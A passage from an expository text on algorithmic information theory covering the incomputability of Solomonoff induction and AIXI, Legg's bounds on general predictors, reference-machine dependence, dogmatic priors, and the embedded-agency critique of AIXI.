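The mixture is incomputable because no program can list exactly those predictors that always give an answer. If a program could list them, another program could compute their mixture, and therefore also the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the mixture predicts. Some predictor on the list would then get every bit of that sequence right while the mixture got every bit wrong, which contradicts the regret bound.

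Solomonoff and Levin solve the problem by allowing programs that may stall, printing some bits and then running for ever without printing another. Such programs are easy to list because nobody has to check which of them will keep printing. The contradiction also disappears, as Sterkenburg explains with functions on whole numbers. Given a list of functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, define a new function by $g(i) = f_i(i)+1$. If $g$ were the seventh function on the list, then $g(7)$ would equal $g(7)+1$, which is impossible for a number. But if the functions may fail to return a value, $g(7)$ can be undefined. Similarly, a program that waits for a stalled predictor's answer before writing the opposite will wait for ever.

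The mixture of this wider class belongs to the class, because membership requires only that a program can approximate the probabilities from below, with estimates that may rise but never fall. A program can approximate $M(x)$ this way by running all other programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$.

A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such quantities, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and a ratio can fall when its denominator rises. Suppose the programs in the earlier toy example, which all fit the data 0101, take different times to reach the fifth bit. The program that prints 0101 and then 1s reaches it first, so the estimated probability of another 1 is 100%. The copying program, which supports both bits equally, lowers the estimate to 75%. The program that repeats 01011 raises it to 80%, and the alternating program, which has most of the weight, lowers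 it to 19%. With four programs we can wait for them all, but with infinitely many, a short, slow program could always overturn the estimate later.

Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the predictions from below, with estimates that never fall. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 rose above one half, then writing a 0, and repeating these steps for ever. Each run of 1s would end, because a sequence that continued with 1s for ever would be computable and the predictor would learn it. Since the estimates never fall, the true probability of a 1 would also be above one half each time we wrote a 0. The predictor would so give the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often on a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's convergence theorem. The predictions are therefore only limit-computable, and their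 estimates can move in either direction before they settle.

Accepting every limit-computable predictor as a method does not avoid Putnam's argument, which applies again one level up. A machine with a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable predictor and write down its contrary sequence. That sequence is itself limit-computable, so no limit-computable predictor can learn every limit-computable sequence. The same argument applies at every higher level.

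Limit-computability is also of limited use to a forecaster who has to give an answer today, because the forecaster must stop the approximation at some point. If the forecaster follows a computable rule, such as stopping after a million steps, the resulting predictor is computable and has a contrary sequence. An incomputable stopping rule would avoid this, but nobody could follow it.

The trade-off does not depend on probabilities either. *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) describes predictors that consist of laws that observations can refute. A universal predictor exists in this setting, but only because the definition does not require that a program can always decide whether observations refute a law.

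### Degrees of incomputability

Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, worked out how far each ideal is from being computable. They ranked the ideals by the kind of question a machine would have to answer to compute them. If a program will eventually print a tenth bit, waiting long enough will confirm it. But no finite wait can settle whether a program will keep printing forever, because a program that is still printing may stop, and one that has paused may print another bit. An ordinary machine can produce guesses that converge on a quantity only if that quantity is limit-computable.

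| Quantity | A procedure that works | A procedure that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior's probability of a string | Estimates that only rise | A program that always finishes |
| Probability of the next bit | Estimates that settle | Estimates that only rise |
| The same, with stalling programs left out | Estimates that settle, given a halting oracle | Estimates that settle (on some reference machines) |
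| An action within a small tolerance of AIXI's best | Estimates that settle | A program that always finishes (on some reference machines) |
| AIXI's exact choice of action | Estimates that settle, given a halting oracle | A program that always finishes |

The third row shows why Solomonoff and Levin's universal prior has to include programs that stall. Excluding them would require deciding which programs print forever, which no algorithm can do in general. Leaving them out would otherwise seem a natural improvement, since nobody observes a sequence that stops.

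Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is incomputable resembles Putnam's argument, with an environment in place of a sequence. Suppose that AIXI's policy were computable. Then some program would describe an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI does, and gives the maximum reward at every step after the agent first acts differently. This environment has some weight in AIXI's prior, say one thousandth. AIXI learns the results of its own actions, so after enough steps without a reward it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum from continuing as before. It expects at least a thousandth from acting differently, so it would do that. But then AIXI would not be following its own policy, which is a contradiction.

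The difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. For a known, computable environment that never stalls, a program can find a near-optimal policy, provided later rewards count for less at a computable rate.

Exact AIXI is harder to approximate than near-optimal AIXI because two actions may have exactly the same value. The estimates of their values, say 0.5001 and 0.4999, can then keep swapping order forever, so the choice never settles. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 can keep its current choice until another action is clearly ahead, so its choice eventually settles. The abstract of Leike and Hutter's paper says that AIXI is not limit-computable, but their results for exact AIXI prove only that it is incomputable.

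They prove the stronger claim for an older definition of AIXI's expected reward, from Hutter's 2005 book, under which even near-optimal actions are not limit-computable. That definition considers only futures in which the environment never ends, which can lead to odd preferences. In one of their examples, an agent using this kind of definition prefers a tiny reward in an environment that continues over a reward of 1 in an environment that then ends. The newer definition describes the goal better and is also easier to approximate.

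*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* holds that any ideal model must at least be limit-computable, since it would otherwise be useless in practice. It also describes an agent that meets this condition and explores more than AIXI does. The agent explores for a while whenever it expects doing so to yield enough information, and otherwise acts almost as AIXI would. The threshold for exploring falls over time, but slowly enough that the share of steps spent exploring approaches zero. With suitable discounting, the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value also approaches zero in every computable environment. Limit-computability therefore allows a very general agent, but it sets no limit on how long each action may take to compute.

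### How long a general predictor must be

The discussion so far leaves open whether a short computable predictor could cover most of what Solomonoff induction covers. Legg answered this question for predictors with unlimited time and data in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Such a predictor predicts each next bit in turn, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one.

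A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always answers 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s. It is much harder to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Let $C_n$ be the set of all infinite sequences with programs of at most $n$ bits. Legg proved that the shortest computable predictor that learns all of them satisfies

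$$n - c \;<\; K(p) \;<\; n + 2\log_2 n + c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants that do not depend on $n$.

The lower bound follows from Putnam's argument. A predictor's contrary sequence has a program only slightly longer than the predictor, because the program runs the predictor and reverses each answer. If the reversal takes 100 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a 1,100-bit program, so it cannot learn all of $C_{1100}$. In general, a predictor needs at least about $n-100$ bits to learn all of $C_n$.

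For the upper bound, Legg built a predictor that contains the number $h$ of programs of at most $n$ bits that print for ever. To predict bit $k+1$, the predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then takes the first of these $h$ programs, in a fixed order, whose output agrees with the data so far, and predicts that program's bit $k+1$.

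Suppose there are only three programs. One prints 0s forever, another prints 0101… forever, and the third prints 0000 and stalls. Here $h=2$. To predict the third bit, the predictor waits until two programs have printed three bits, and the stalling program may be one of them. To predict the fifth bit, it waits until two programs have printed five bits, which only the two that never stall can do. The stalling program therefore can't affect predictions from the fifth bit on. Without $h$, the predictor could wait forever for a fifth bit from the third program, or stop waiting too soon and discard a slow program that was correct.

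There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, so writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. For $n=1{,}000$ the total is about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length. No short program can compute $h$ from $n$ in general, because the predictor could then use that program instead of the stored number and would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

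This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to turn the short definition into an equally short program. Solomonoff induction has a one-line definition and learns the sequences in every $C_n$, but a computable predictor that fits on a page of Python (about 24,000 bits) will fail to learn some patterns much more complex than that. Legg concludes that no theory of prediction that specifies an algorithm can be both elegant and highly general. He adds that the result extends to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict those rewards.

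Even if mathematicians had the most general predictors, they could not prove that these predictors were so general. A program could search through all the proofs in a consistent formal system, such as the usual axioms of mathematics, for one showing that some particular predictor learns all of $C_n$. The program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If it found a proof, it would print the predictor, so the predictor would have a description of roughly $\log_2 n$ bits. But by Legg's bound, any predictor that learns all of $C_n$ needs at least about $n$ bits. So for large enough $n$, no such proof exists, even though such predictors do. Legg estimated that this limit is reached at an $n$ of around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He inferred that beyond some point, developing very general predictors must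 become mainly experimental.

### Replacing the stored number with a deadline

In Legg's construction, $h$ takes up nearly all of the predictor's length, and it is used only to distinguish slow programs from stalled ones. A time limit can also distinguish them. The following argument adapts his construction to a general time limit; one of his lemmas proves the case in which a program prints bit $k$ within $2^k$ steps.

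We can choose a time limit that a short program can calculate, such as 1,000 steps per bit, and consider only sequences that some program prints within it. Before predicting bit $k+1$, the predictor runs every program of at most $k$ bits until the deadline for that bit. It discards programs that miss the deadline or disagree with the data, then predicts the bit printed by the first remaining program in order of length.

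Suppose the shortest program that prints the sequence on time has 100 bits. Once the predictor has seen 100 bits, that program is always among its candidates. Fewer than $2^{101}$ programs come before it in the order. Any of them that prints a different sequence will eventually fail to match the data, and any that stalls will eventually miss every deadline. A program that prints the right sequence but is sometimes late still gives correct predictions whenever the predictor uses it. So the predictor makes only finitely many errors. The same short predictor also works for sequences whose programs have 1,000 bits or a million.

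This is consistent with Putnam's argument. The predictor still has a contrary sequence, but computing each bit of it requires running all those programs first, which takes far longer than the deadline allows. The sequences that force a predictor to be long are extremely slow to compute.

However, the predictor needs an enormous amount of computation. Even if it runs only programs of up to 50 bits, for 1,000 steps each per prediction, it needs about $2\times10^{18}$ steps per bit. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second could do this in about two seconds, but with programs of up to 100 bits it would need about 80 million years per bit.

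Legg notes that his bound holds again if the measure of complexity also counts computing time. A sequence that contradicts a predictor at every step takes hardly more time to compute than the predictor's own answers. So if a predictor must be about as fast as the programs it learns from, it must also be about as long as the longest of them. The exhaustive predictor can be short because it has exponentially more time than the programs that generate the sequences it predicts.

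Legg's theorem is therefore weaker evidence against a short core of intelligence than it first appears. It covers all computable sequences, including those that no physical process could produce before the Sun burns out. Any data that reaches a learner was produced in time to reach it. If the process that produced it was computable, some time limit applies, although that limit may be far beyond the learner's own budget. A short general predictor exists for the sequences computable within any such limit, but it is hopelessly slow. Legg called the problem trivial if only the sequences have a time limit. He suggested limiting the predictors' time too and asking how quickly they learn, which is the problem that practical time-limited algorithms face.

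### Whether an unreachable ideal can be a standard

Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method". Someone might answer that Solomonoff and Levin found the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, since their predictor is fully general and almost computable. Sterkenburg replies that one could equally call it unsatisfactory on both counts. And if computability no longer matters, a more natural choice is to mix only the computable predictors that never stall. That mixture is also reliable for every computable source, and its probabilities always add up to one.

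Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no computable predictor is universal, but defend Solomonoff induction as a description of the best possible inference with unlimited computing power. They expect it to be a useful baseline for understanding where real AI systems fall short. Solomonoff had likewise called his theory a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems. Philosophers similarly defend ideals of rationality as norms that people can approximate but not satisfy. Approximating Solomonoff induction seems straightforward, because one can cap the length and running time of the programs and then raise the caps.

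Sterkenburg doubts that this gives researchers any guidance. Every computable predictor is an approximation of the ideal in this sense, since one can choose a reference machine and caps under which that predictor is the only one that runs. Saying that machine learning is moving towards Solomonoff induction would then exclude nothing. As advice, it amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and it does not tell anyone which approximation will work better next year. Every approximation also loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its reliability on all computable patterns. (The philosopher Sven Neth combines this with the choice of reference machine to pose a dilemma for defenders of the theory.)

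Despite these objections, we can still use the standard to show that a predictor falls short of the ideal. Suppose one predictor loses 1,000,000 bits on a large body of text, and another, whose program is 50,000 bits long, loses only 700,000. By the regret bound, Solomonoff induction would lose at most about 750,000 bits, so the first predictor is at least about 250,000 bits worse than the ideal on this text. But no such comparison can show that the second predictor is close to the ideal. A program can approximate $M$ only from below, so a better explanation of the text may always be found.

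A practitioner could have learned that the second predictor is better just by comparing the two losses, so Sterkenburg's doubts seem right about choosing between existing methods. The ideal is more useful for explaining why one predictor beats another. By Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem, a rival can do much better than the ideal predictor only if the rival's code already contained information about the data. Comparing existing methods could not establish this for every possible rival, and the theorem holds even if no one can run the ideal.

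## The objection that everything depends on the reference machine

Solomonoff's prior, AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score all measure simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Defenders of the theory usually reply with a theorem that limits how much the choice of language can matter. This reply works well for long-run prediction, poorly for the first few hundred observations, and not at all for AIXI.

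### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. Since $U$ can imitate any machine, some string $t$ makes it imitate $V$. Given $t$ followed by any program $p$, $U$ prints whatever $V$ would print for $p$ alone. The string $t$ is a translator, much like a Python interpreter written in another language. If the shortest translator has $c$ bits, then for every string $x$

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

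To prove this, take the shortest program $p$ that prints $x$ on $V$. Then $t$ followed by $p$ prints $x$ on $U$ and has $K_V(x)+c$ bits, so the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ is no longer than that. A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with the machines swapped. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, whatever $x$ is.

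The same is true of probabilities. Every program for $V$ has a counterpart for $U$ that is $c$ bits longer, so $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$. By the regret argument, on any sequence a predictor based on $U$ loses at most $c$ bits more in total than one based on $V$. As *Law without law* (2017) explains, researchers use inequalities like these to justify picking an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything with respect to it.

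The translators in the two directions can have very different lengths. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts with an ordinary machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, and a string $s$ of a million coin flips. He then defines a machine $U_{\text{bad}}$ that prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, $U_{\text{bad}}$ runs the rest of it as $U_{\text{nice}}$ would. The probability of $s$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the first machine and more than one half on the second. Yet $U_{\text{bad}}$ can imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$ with one extra bit, so every other string becomes at most one bit more complex, and predictions made with $U_{\text{bad}}$ would be almost as good. A machine does lasting damage to predictions only if ordinary programs become long on it.

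### A thousand bits in the long run and in the short run

Suppose the translators between two machines are each 1,000 bits long. Over a billion predictions, the machines' average losses differ by at most a millionth of a bit per prediction, which is negligible.

Suppose two hypotheses take 40 and 50 bits on the first machine, so the shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight of the other. The theorem allows the first hypothesis to take 1,040 bits on the second machine and the other to take 20. The second hypothesis would then start with about $10^{307}$ times the weight of the first. The theorem therefore allows any ranking of hypotheses of about 50 bits.

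Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow a run of ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. But one can design a "gruesome" machine on which the second program is shorter. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, and in a language with "grue" as a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is the simpler hypothesis.

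If a gruesome machine needs a 1,000-bit translator to run ordinary programs, its predictor could assign a 75% probability to a switch to 1 at each of the first 500 steps and be wrong every time. Each error adds two bits of loss, so after 500 errors the predictor has reached the 1,000-bit limit set by the translator's length, and from then on it must do about as well as an ordinary one. A forecaster with only 200 observations would never see the improvement.

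The same problem affects the choice between statistical models. If two ordinary models with 10 and 12 parameters fit a million observations equally well, the logarithmic terms in Troiani and Murfet's bound differ by about 20 bits. A change of machine that altered the models' relative description lengths by 1,000 bits would outweigh this difference until there were about $10^{301}$ observations.

### A prior that makes AIXI afraid to explore

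A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so its errors eventually correct a bad prior, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. In one of the earlier lever examples, it never tried the better lever because a short program made that lever fatal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to build a "dogmatic prior" that keeps AIXI to almost any given behaviour by assigning a high probability to disaster if it deviates.

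Suppose the first of two levers always gives a reward of 0.5, and the total reward is scaled so that its highest possible value is 1. The following prior makes AIXI pull the first lever forever.

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior $\xi$ and the policy "always pull the first lever".
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows this policy. After any other action, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. It belongs to the class of hypotheses in AIXI's prior, because a program can compute the policy and approximate $\xi$ from below.
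3. Form a new prior that gives $\nu$ a weight of 1/2 and $\xi$ a weight of 1/200. It still gives every environment some weight, so it is a universal prior. After rescaling, the shares are 100/101 and 1/101.
4. Compare the two levers. The second is worth nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. The first is worth 0.5.
5. Pull the first lever and update. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the result the same probability, so their shares remain 100/101 and 1/101, and the comparison comes out the same way at every later step.

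AIXI will abandon the policy only if the policy's expected reward under $\xi$ falls to about 0.01. It will therefore never learn whether the second lever would give a reward of 1 every time.

This prior predicts almost as well as $\xi$. It contains $\xi$ with a weight of 1/200, so its total log loss is at most eight bits higher than that of $\xi$ on any sequence of observations and rewards. A change of prior that barely affects prediction can therefore determine everything an agent does, which is why the invariance theorem has no equivalent for AIXI.

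The construction works for any computable policy whose expected reward stays above some small threshold. If AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. Such a prior can also trap AIXI in any loop of actions that yields a little reward. An agent that maximizes only the next reward is an exception, because a threat to later rewards does not affect its choices. Hutter's positive result for narrower classes of environments also still holds where every mistake is reversible and the agent plans further and further ahead.

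Removing environments like $\nu$ that imitate the entire mixture doesn't help either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof by pairing every environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent obeys but gives no reward once the agent disobeys. The prior then puts much more weight on the copies.

Leike and Hutter give a second example for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions. Their machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and swaps the two actions at each step where the key has a 1. Since the key is random, each action the agent chooses is equally likely to be swapped or left unchanged. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so AIXI ranks them equally.

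### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy can improve on it in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. If a rival differs from a given policy, there is some history after which the two act differently. Some environment produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the given policy does, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not improve on the given policy in the Pareto sense. Even an agent that ignores all its observations is therefore Pareto optimal.

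AIXI's top Legg–Hutter score holds only if the score and the agent use the same reference machine. Suppose AIXI, built with one machine, would start by pressing a red button. We can choose a second machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where pressing red first leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Under the second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This environment is computable even though AIXI is not, because its program only has to contain AIXI's first action.

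We can also keep the scale fixed and give AIXI a dogmatic prior that brings its score as close as we like to the minimum. And for any computable policy, including "do nothing", we can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Agents that explore more do have a guarantee that holds on every reference machine, but they risk trying something ruinous.

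These machines are deliberately perverse, and nobody proposes to build an agent with one. The results still matter because the claim that AIXI is optimal must be qualified with "on a sensible machine", and the theory does not define "sensible".

### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction mainly complain that the choice of reference machine seems arbitrary and that the prior is incomputable. Defenders answer the first complaint by saying that all universal priors eventually agree, and the second by saying that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't give both answers at once.

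The first answer relies on the fact that any two universal priors dominate each other, so they give zero probability to exactly the same events. A theorem from 1962 implies that two Bayesians with such priors, given the same data, will almost surely come to agree about every event. "Almost surely" allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that every pair of these predictors has sequences on which their predictions never converge.

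A computable approximation does not meet the condition this theorem needs. By Putnam's argument, it never gives the next bit of its own contrary sequence a probability above one half, so it gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ and the whole sequence a probability of zero. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Neth uses a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart to show that one of the two must then give positive probability to data on which they approach total disagreement.

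Two simple predictors show how this can happen. One treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and the other gives every bit a 100% probability of being 0. After a million 0s, the first still gives the next bit a 50% probability of being 0. It gives a 0% probability to all later bits being 0, while the second gives that 100%.

A defender could accept only approximations that agree on which events have zero probability. But these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. Or they might say the approximations are merely tools for reporting an underlying incomputable prior. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have such a prior, because such an agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one.

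The dilemma is a sound argument about eventual agreement, but a weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose we limit the running time of programs on both machines, but give $V$ enough extra time to run a translator for $U$. The limited mixture on $V$ then contains a translated copy of every program in the limited mixture on $U$, so its total loss exceeds that of the mixture on $U$ by at most the translator's length. This guarantee covers only the predictor with the larger time budget, and a 1,000-bit translator is as much of a problem in the short run as before.

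### The search for a natural machine

The simplest solution would be to justify one machine as the standard. Müller tried to derive a standard from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. $U_{\text{bad}}$ turns into $U_{\text{nice}}$ after reading a single 1, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ turns into $U_{\text{bad}}$ only after reading a particular string of about a million bits. If we feed in random bits, the machine will therefore be $U_{\text{nice}}$ nearly all the time. The share of time spent as each machine could serve as its weight, and a weighted average over all universal machines would give a complexity that favours no single one.

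Unfortunately, no such weights exist for the full set of universal machines. Müller constructs an endless series of them to prove this. The first reads one bit, becomes an ordinary universal machine if the bit is 0, and otherwise becomes the second in the series. The second reads two bits, becomes the ordinary machine if both are 0, and otherwise becomes the third. The chance of never leaving the series is

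$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdots \approx 0.29$$

so the process can drift away for good, and the shares never settle.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Renaming the outputs of all machines by some computable rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1, does not affect which machines can imitate which. Weights based on imitation must therefore give a string and its renamed version the same probability. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities can have a finite sum only if they are all zero. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable weights, but renaming their outputs gives another set that is just as natural. Similarly, in physics, we can describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and neither order is more correct. Müller concludes that every attempt to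 remove the dependence on the machine must fail in the same way.

This argument applies to criteria that treat all renamings alike. It does not rule out choosing a machine for practical or physical reasons, but those reasons then need defending. Leike and Hutter consider accepting only machines that have short translators to and from a trusted one, but object that this merely moves the choice to the trusted machine. By their own figures, this test would also fail to exclude some dogmatic machines. For a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, the translator in one direction takes about seven bits. The translator in the other direction takes little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the favoured policy and the threshold, so it is also short if the policy is "do nothing".

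Small differences between plausible machines can matter as well, as they did for the ranking of agents in Vadinský's tests.

### Giving the machine everything already known

Ebtekar and colleagues reply to this objection by giving the machine its user's background information. Let $U$ be a fixed machine and $q$ a store of that information, such as a copy of the World Wide Web. Then $M^q(x)$ is the probability that $U$ prints a string starting with $x$ when it runs a random program that can look things up in $q$.

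This makes most translators very short. If the store contains interpreters for a million languages, a program can select one by its number, which takes at most 39 bits in the paper's encoding. A 1,000-bit translator then shrinks to at most 39 bits plus a fixed overhead for the lookup.

Their main theorem compares $M^q$ with any rival predictor $\mu_p$, where $p$ is the rival's code. Write $L$ for total log loss and $M^{p,q}$ for the same universal predictor with $p$ added to its store. Then

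$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \;\le\; \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm on the right is the number of bits that $M^q$ would save on the data if it could read the rival's code as well as the store. The constant depends only on $U$.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The difference in loss on the left equals $\log_2 (\mu_p(x)/M^q(x))$.
2. A universal predictor with $p$ in its store can run the rival by using a short fixed program. Hence $M^p(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\mu_p(x)$.
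3. A universal predictor that can read both $p$ and $q$ can ignore $q$, again by using a short fixed program. Hence $M^{p,q}(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $M^p(x)$. Replacing $\mu_p(x)$ with $M^{p,q}(x)$ therefore adds at most a constant.

Suppose that $x$ records the winners of 1,000 evenly matched football games next year. $M^q$ will have a loss of about 1,000 bits. A rival with the results in its code will have almost no loss, which the theorem permits because the code contains about 1,000 bits of information about the data. Another rival's code might contain a million random bits unrelated to football. The usual regret bound depends on the rival's length, so it would permit this rival a lead of a million bits, but the new theorem limits the lead to the constant.

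A second theorem limits how much anyone can gain by searching for a better rival. If someone writes $r$ bits of new code that uses the store and coin flips to produce a predictor, that predictor contains on average at most $r$ bits of extra information about the data, plus a constant. The bound also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits through luck is less than one in a million.

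This is a good answer to Neth's gruesome machine, at least for people who do not already think in gruesome terms. It explains why we may use our own languages and background knowledge, and why we need not regret that another machine would have predicted better. But it does not remove the dependence on the machine. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can build a finite store into another universal machine, so their method is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a machine that suits its user. We must also choose $U$ so that the hidden constants are small. They suggest a machine that everyone can agree on, perhaps one that is easy to build from physical components.

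The theorem also applies only to log loss. If we instead have the predictor guess each bit and count its mistakes, there is a sequence on which $M^q$ is wrong every time. On that sequence, either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 is right at least half the time, although neither rule contains any real information about the data. The theorem does not answer the objection for AIXI either. A dogmatic prior adds at most eight bits of log loss, so a guarantee that ignores constants cannot distinguish it from a sensible prior.

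### Whether the core is still compact

A store the size of the Web adds only one symbol, $q$, to the definition. But on a new problem with little data, most of the predictor's advantage over a beginner would come from the store, so it is fair to ask whether the core is still short.

A learner can also acquire the contents of the store by experience. Solomonoff induction can start with an empty store and read the old data as the beginning of one long sequence. This can lead to different predictions than keeping the data in the store. After a very long run of 0s, a predictor that read them as part of the sequence predicts another 0 with near certainty. A predictor that has them in its store treats the next bit as the start of a new problem, so it still gives a 1 substantial probability. Ebtekar and colleagues find that reading the data as part of the sequence is better for minimizing total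 loss over many problems, while keeping them in the store gives a separate guarantee for each problem. In either case, the short definition describes the learner and the store holds what it has learned, as with training code and trained weights.

Ebtekar and colleagues note that some of the store is not experience but code that people worked out by mathematical reasoning and tests on old data. A learner in 1960 with unlimited computing power could in principle have derived that code, but not later political events or the readings of telescopes not yet built. They suggest that with infinite computing power, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It is an open question how much of that design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

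A learner with unlimited computing power can keep its core short, because its store needs to contain only facts about the world. A limited learner also needs the methods that others took a long time to find, and it may not have enough computing power to rediscover them. If those methods are long, the part of its intelligence that did not come from observation is long too.

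## The objection that the agent is left out of its own world

In AIXI's equation, the agent appears only as the source of the actions fed into each program, and critics say this is a large part of why the equation is so short. A real agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and the equation leaves out the consequences of that.

Because AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can reproduce AIXI's own choices, none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI or a rival of the same kind. If two AIXIs play each other, neither one's hypotheses include the true environment, so the theorem that their predictions converge no longer applies.

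Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and may meet copies of herself. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but nobody has an equally good theory of agents like Emmy.

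### Damage to the agent's own hardware

The standard illustration is a robot that considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. Numbers help show where the calculation goes wrong. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 for each step it works and nothing for each step it idles. With ten steps left, and at this step only, someone offers it a single payment of 1 for a component of its processor. Without the component, the processor can output only "idle". Selling therefore earns a total of 1, while working for all ten steps earns 5.

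AIXI sells because it values the sale at 1 now plus nine more steps of work at 0.5 each, or 5.5. The error comes from the maxima in the equation, which are taken as if AIXI will perform the best available action at every later step. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states the underlying assumption that the agent's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment overwrites it.

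AIXI can represent many other kinds of damage. It can learn that a broken arm lifts nothing, because the arm belongs to the environment. It even has a hypothesis that predicts the right total, in which work earns no reward once the component is gone. But that hypothesis needs extra program length for the exception, and nothing in the robot's history before the sale supports it. After the sale, the robot only idles and receives no reward, which fits the ordinary hypothesis equally well. The programs receive the actions as input, so AIXI never calculates how probable its own actions were. A long run of idling that it did not choose is therefore not evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

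### Why this is more than an idealization

A defender could reply that every theory simplifies, and that Shannon's unlimited chess search was also impossible to run. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theorist may study a program nobody would run. They object that AIXI defines rational action only for an agent much bigger than its world, whereas an embedded agent has to solve different kinds of problems. If the true environment is not among AIXI's hypotheses, its predictions still satisfy their regret bound against every computable predictor, but the known optimality results for its actions no longer hold. So when Genewein and colleagues call universal AI "theoretically well understood", Demski and Garrabrant could agree about agents that stand outside their world and still maintain that embedded agents are the case that matters.

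One of their examples shows that even choosing the larger of two sums becomes difficult for an agent that can reason about its own code. A program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, it takes the 5:

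1. Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".
2. If $S$ has a proof, the program finds it and takes the 5.
3. In that case $S$ is true. The program does get 5, and in logic any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, including the one about the 10.
4. So a proof of $S$ would make $S$ true, and the program's own logic can establish this. Löb's theorem of 1955 says that whenever a system can prove "a proof of $S$ would make $S$ true", it can prove $S$. The proof therefore exists, and the program acts on it.

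AIXI does not have this problem, because it treats its own action as a free input and not as a fact about the world that it could prove in advance. The same treatment kept the robot from predicting that it would idle.

### Uncertainty about one's own calculations

AIXI's equation also assumes that the agent has the output of every program at once. A real agent may know the exact laws of its world and still be unable to work out what they imply, just as someone can know the definition of π without knowing its quadrillionth digit. Bayesian updating does not help much, because it requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data, which the agent may not have calculated yet.

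Demski and Garrabrant explain why we can't fix this simply by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating them whenever a proof turns up. An extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and the probabilities can swing back and forth forever as proofs come in.

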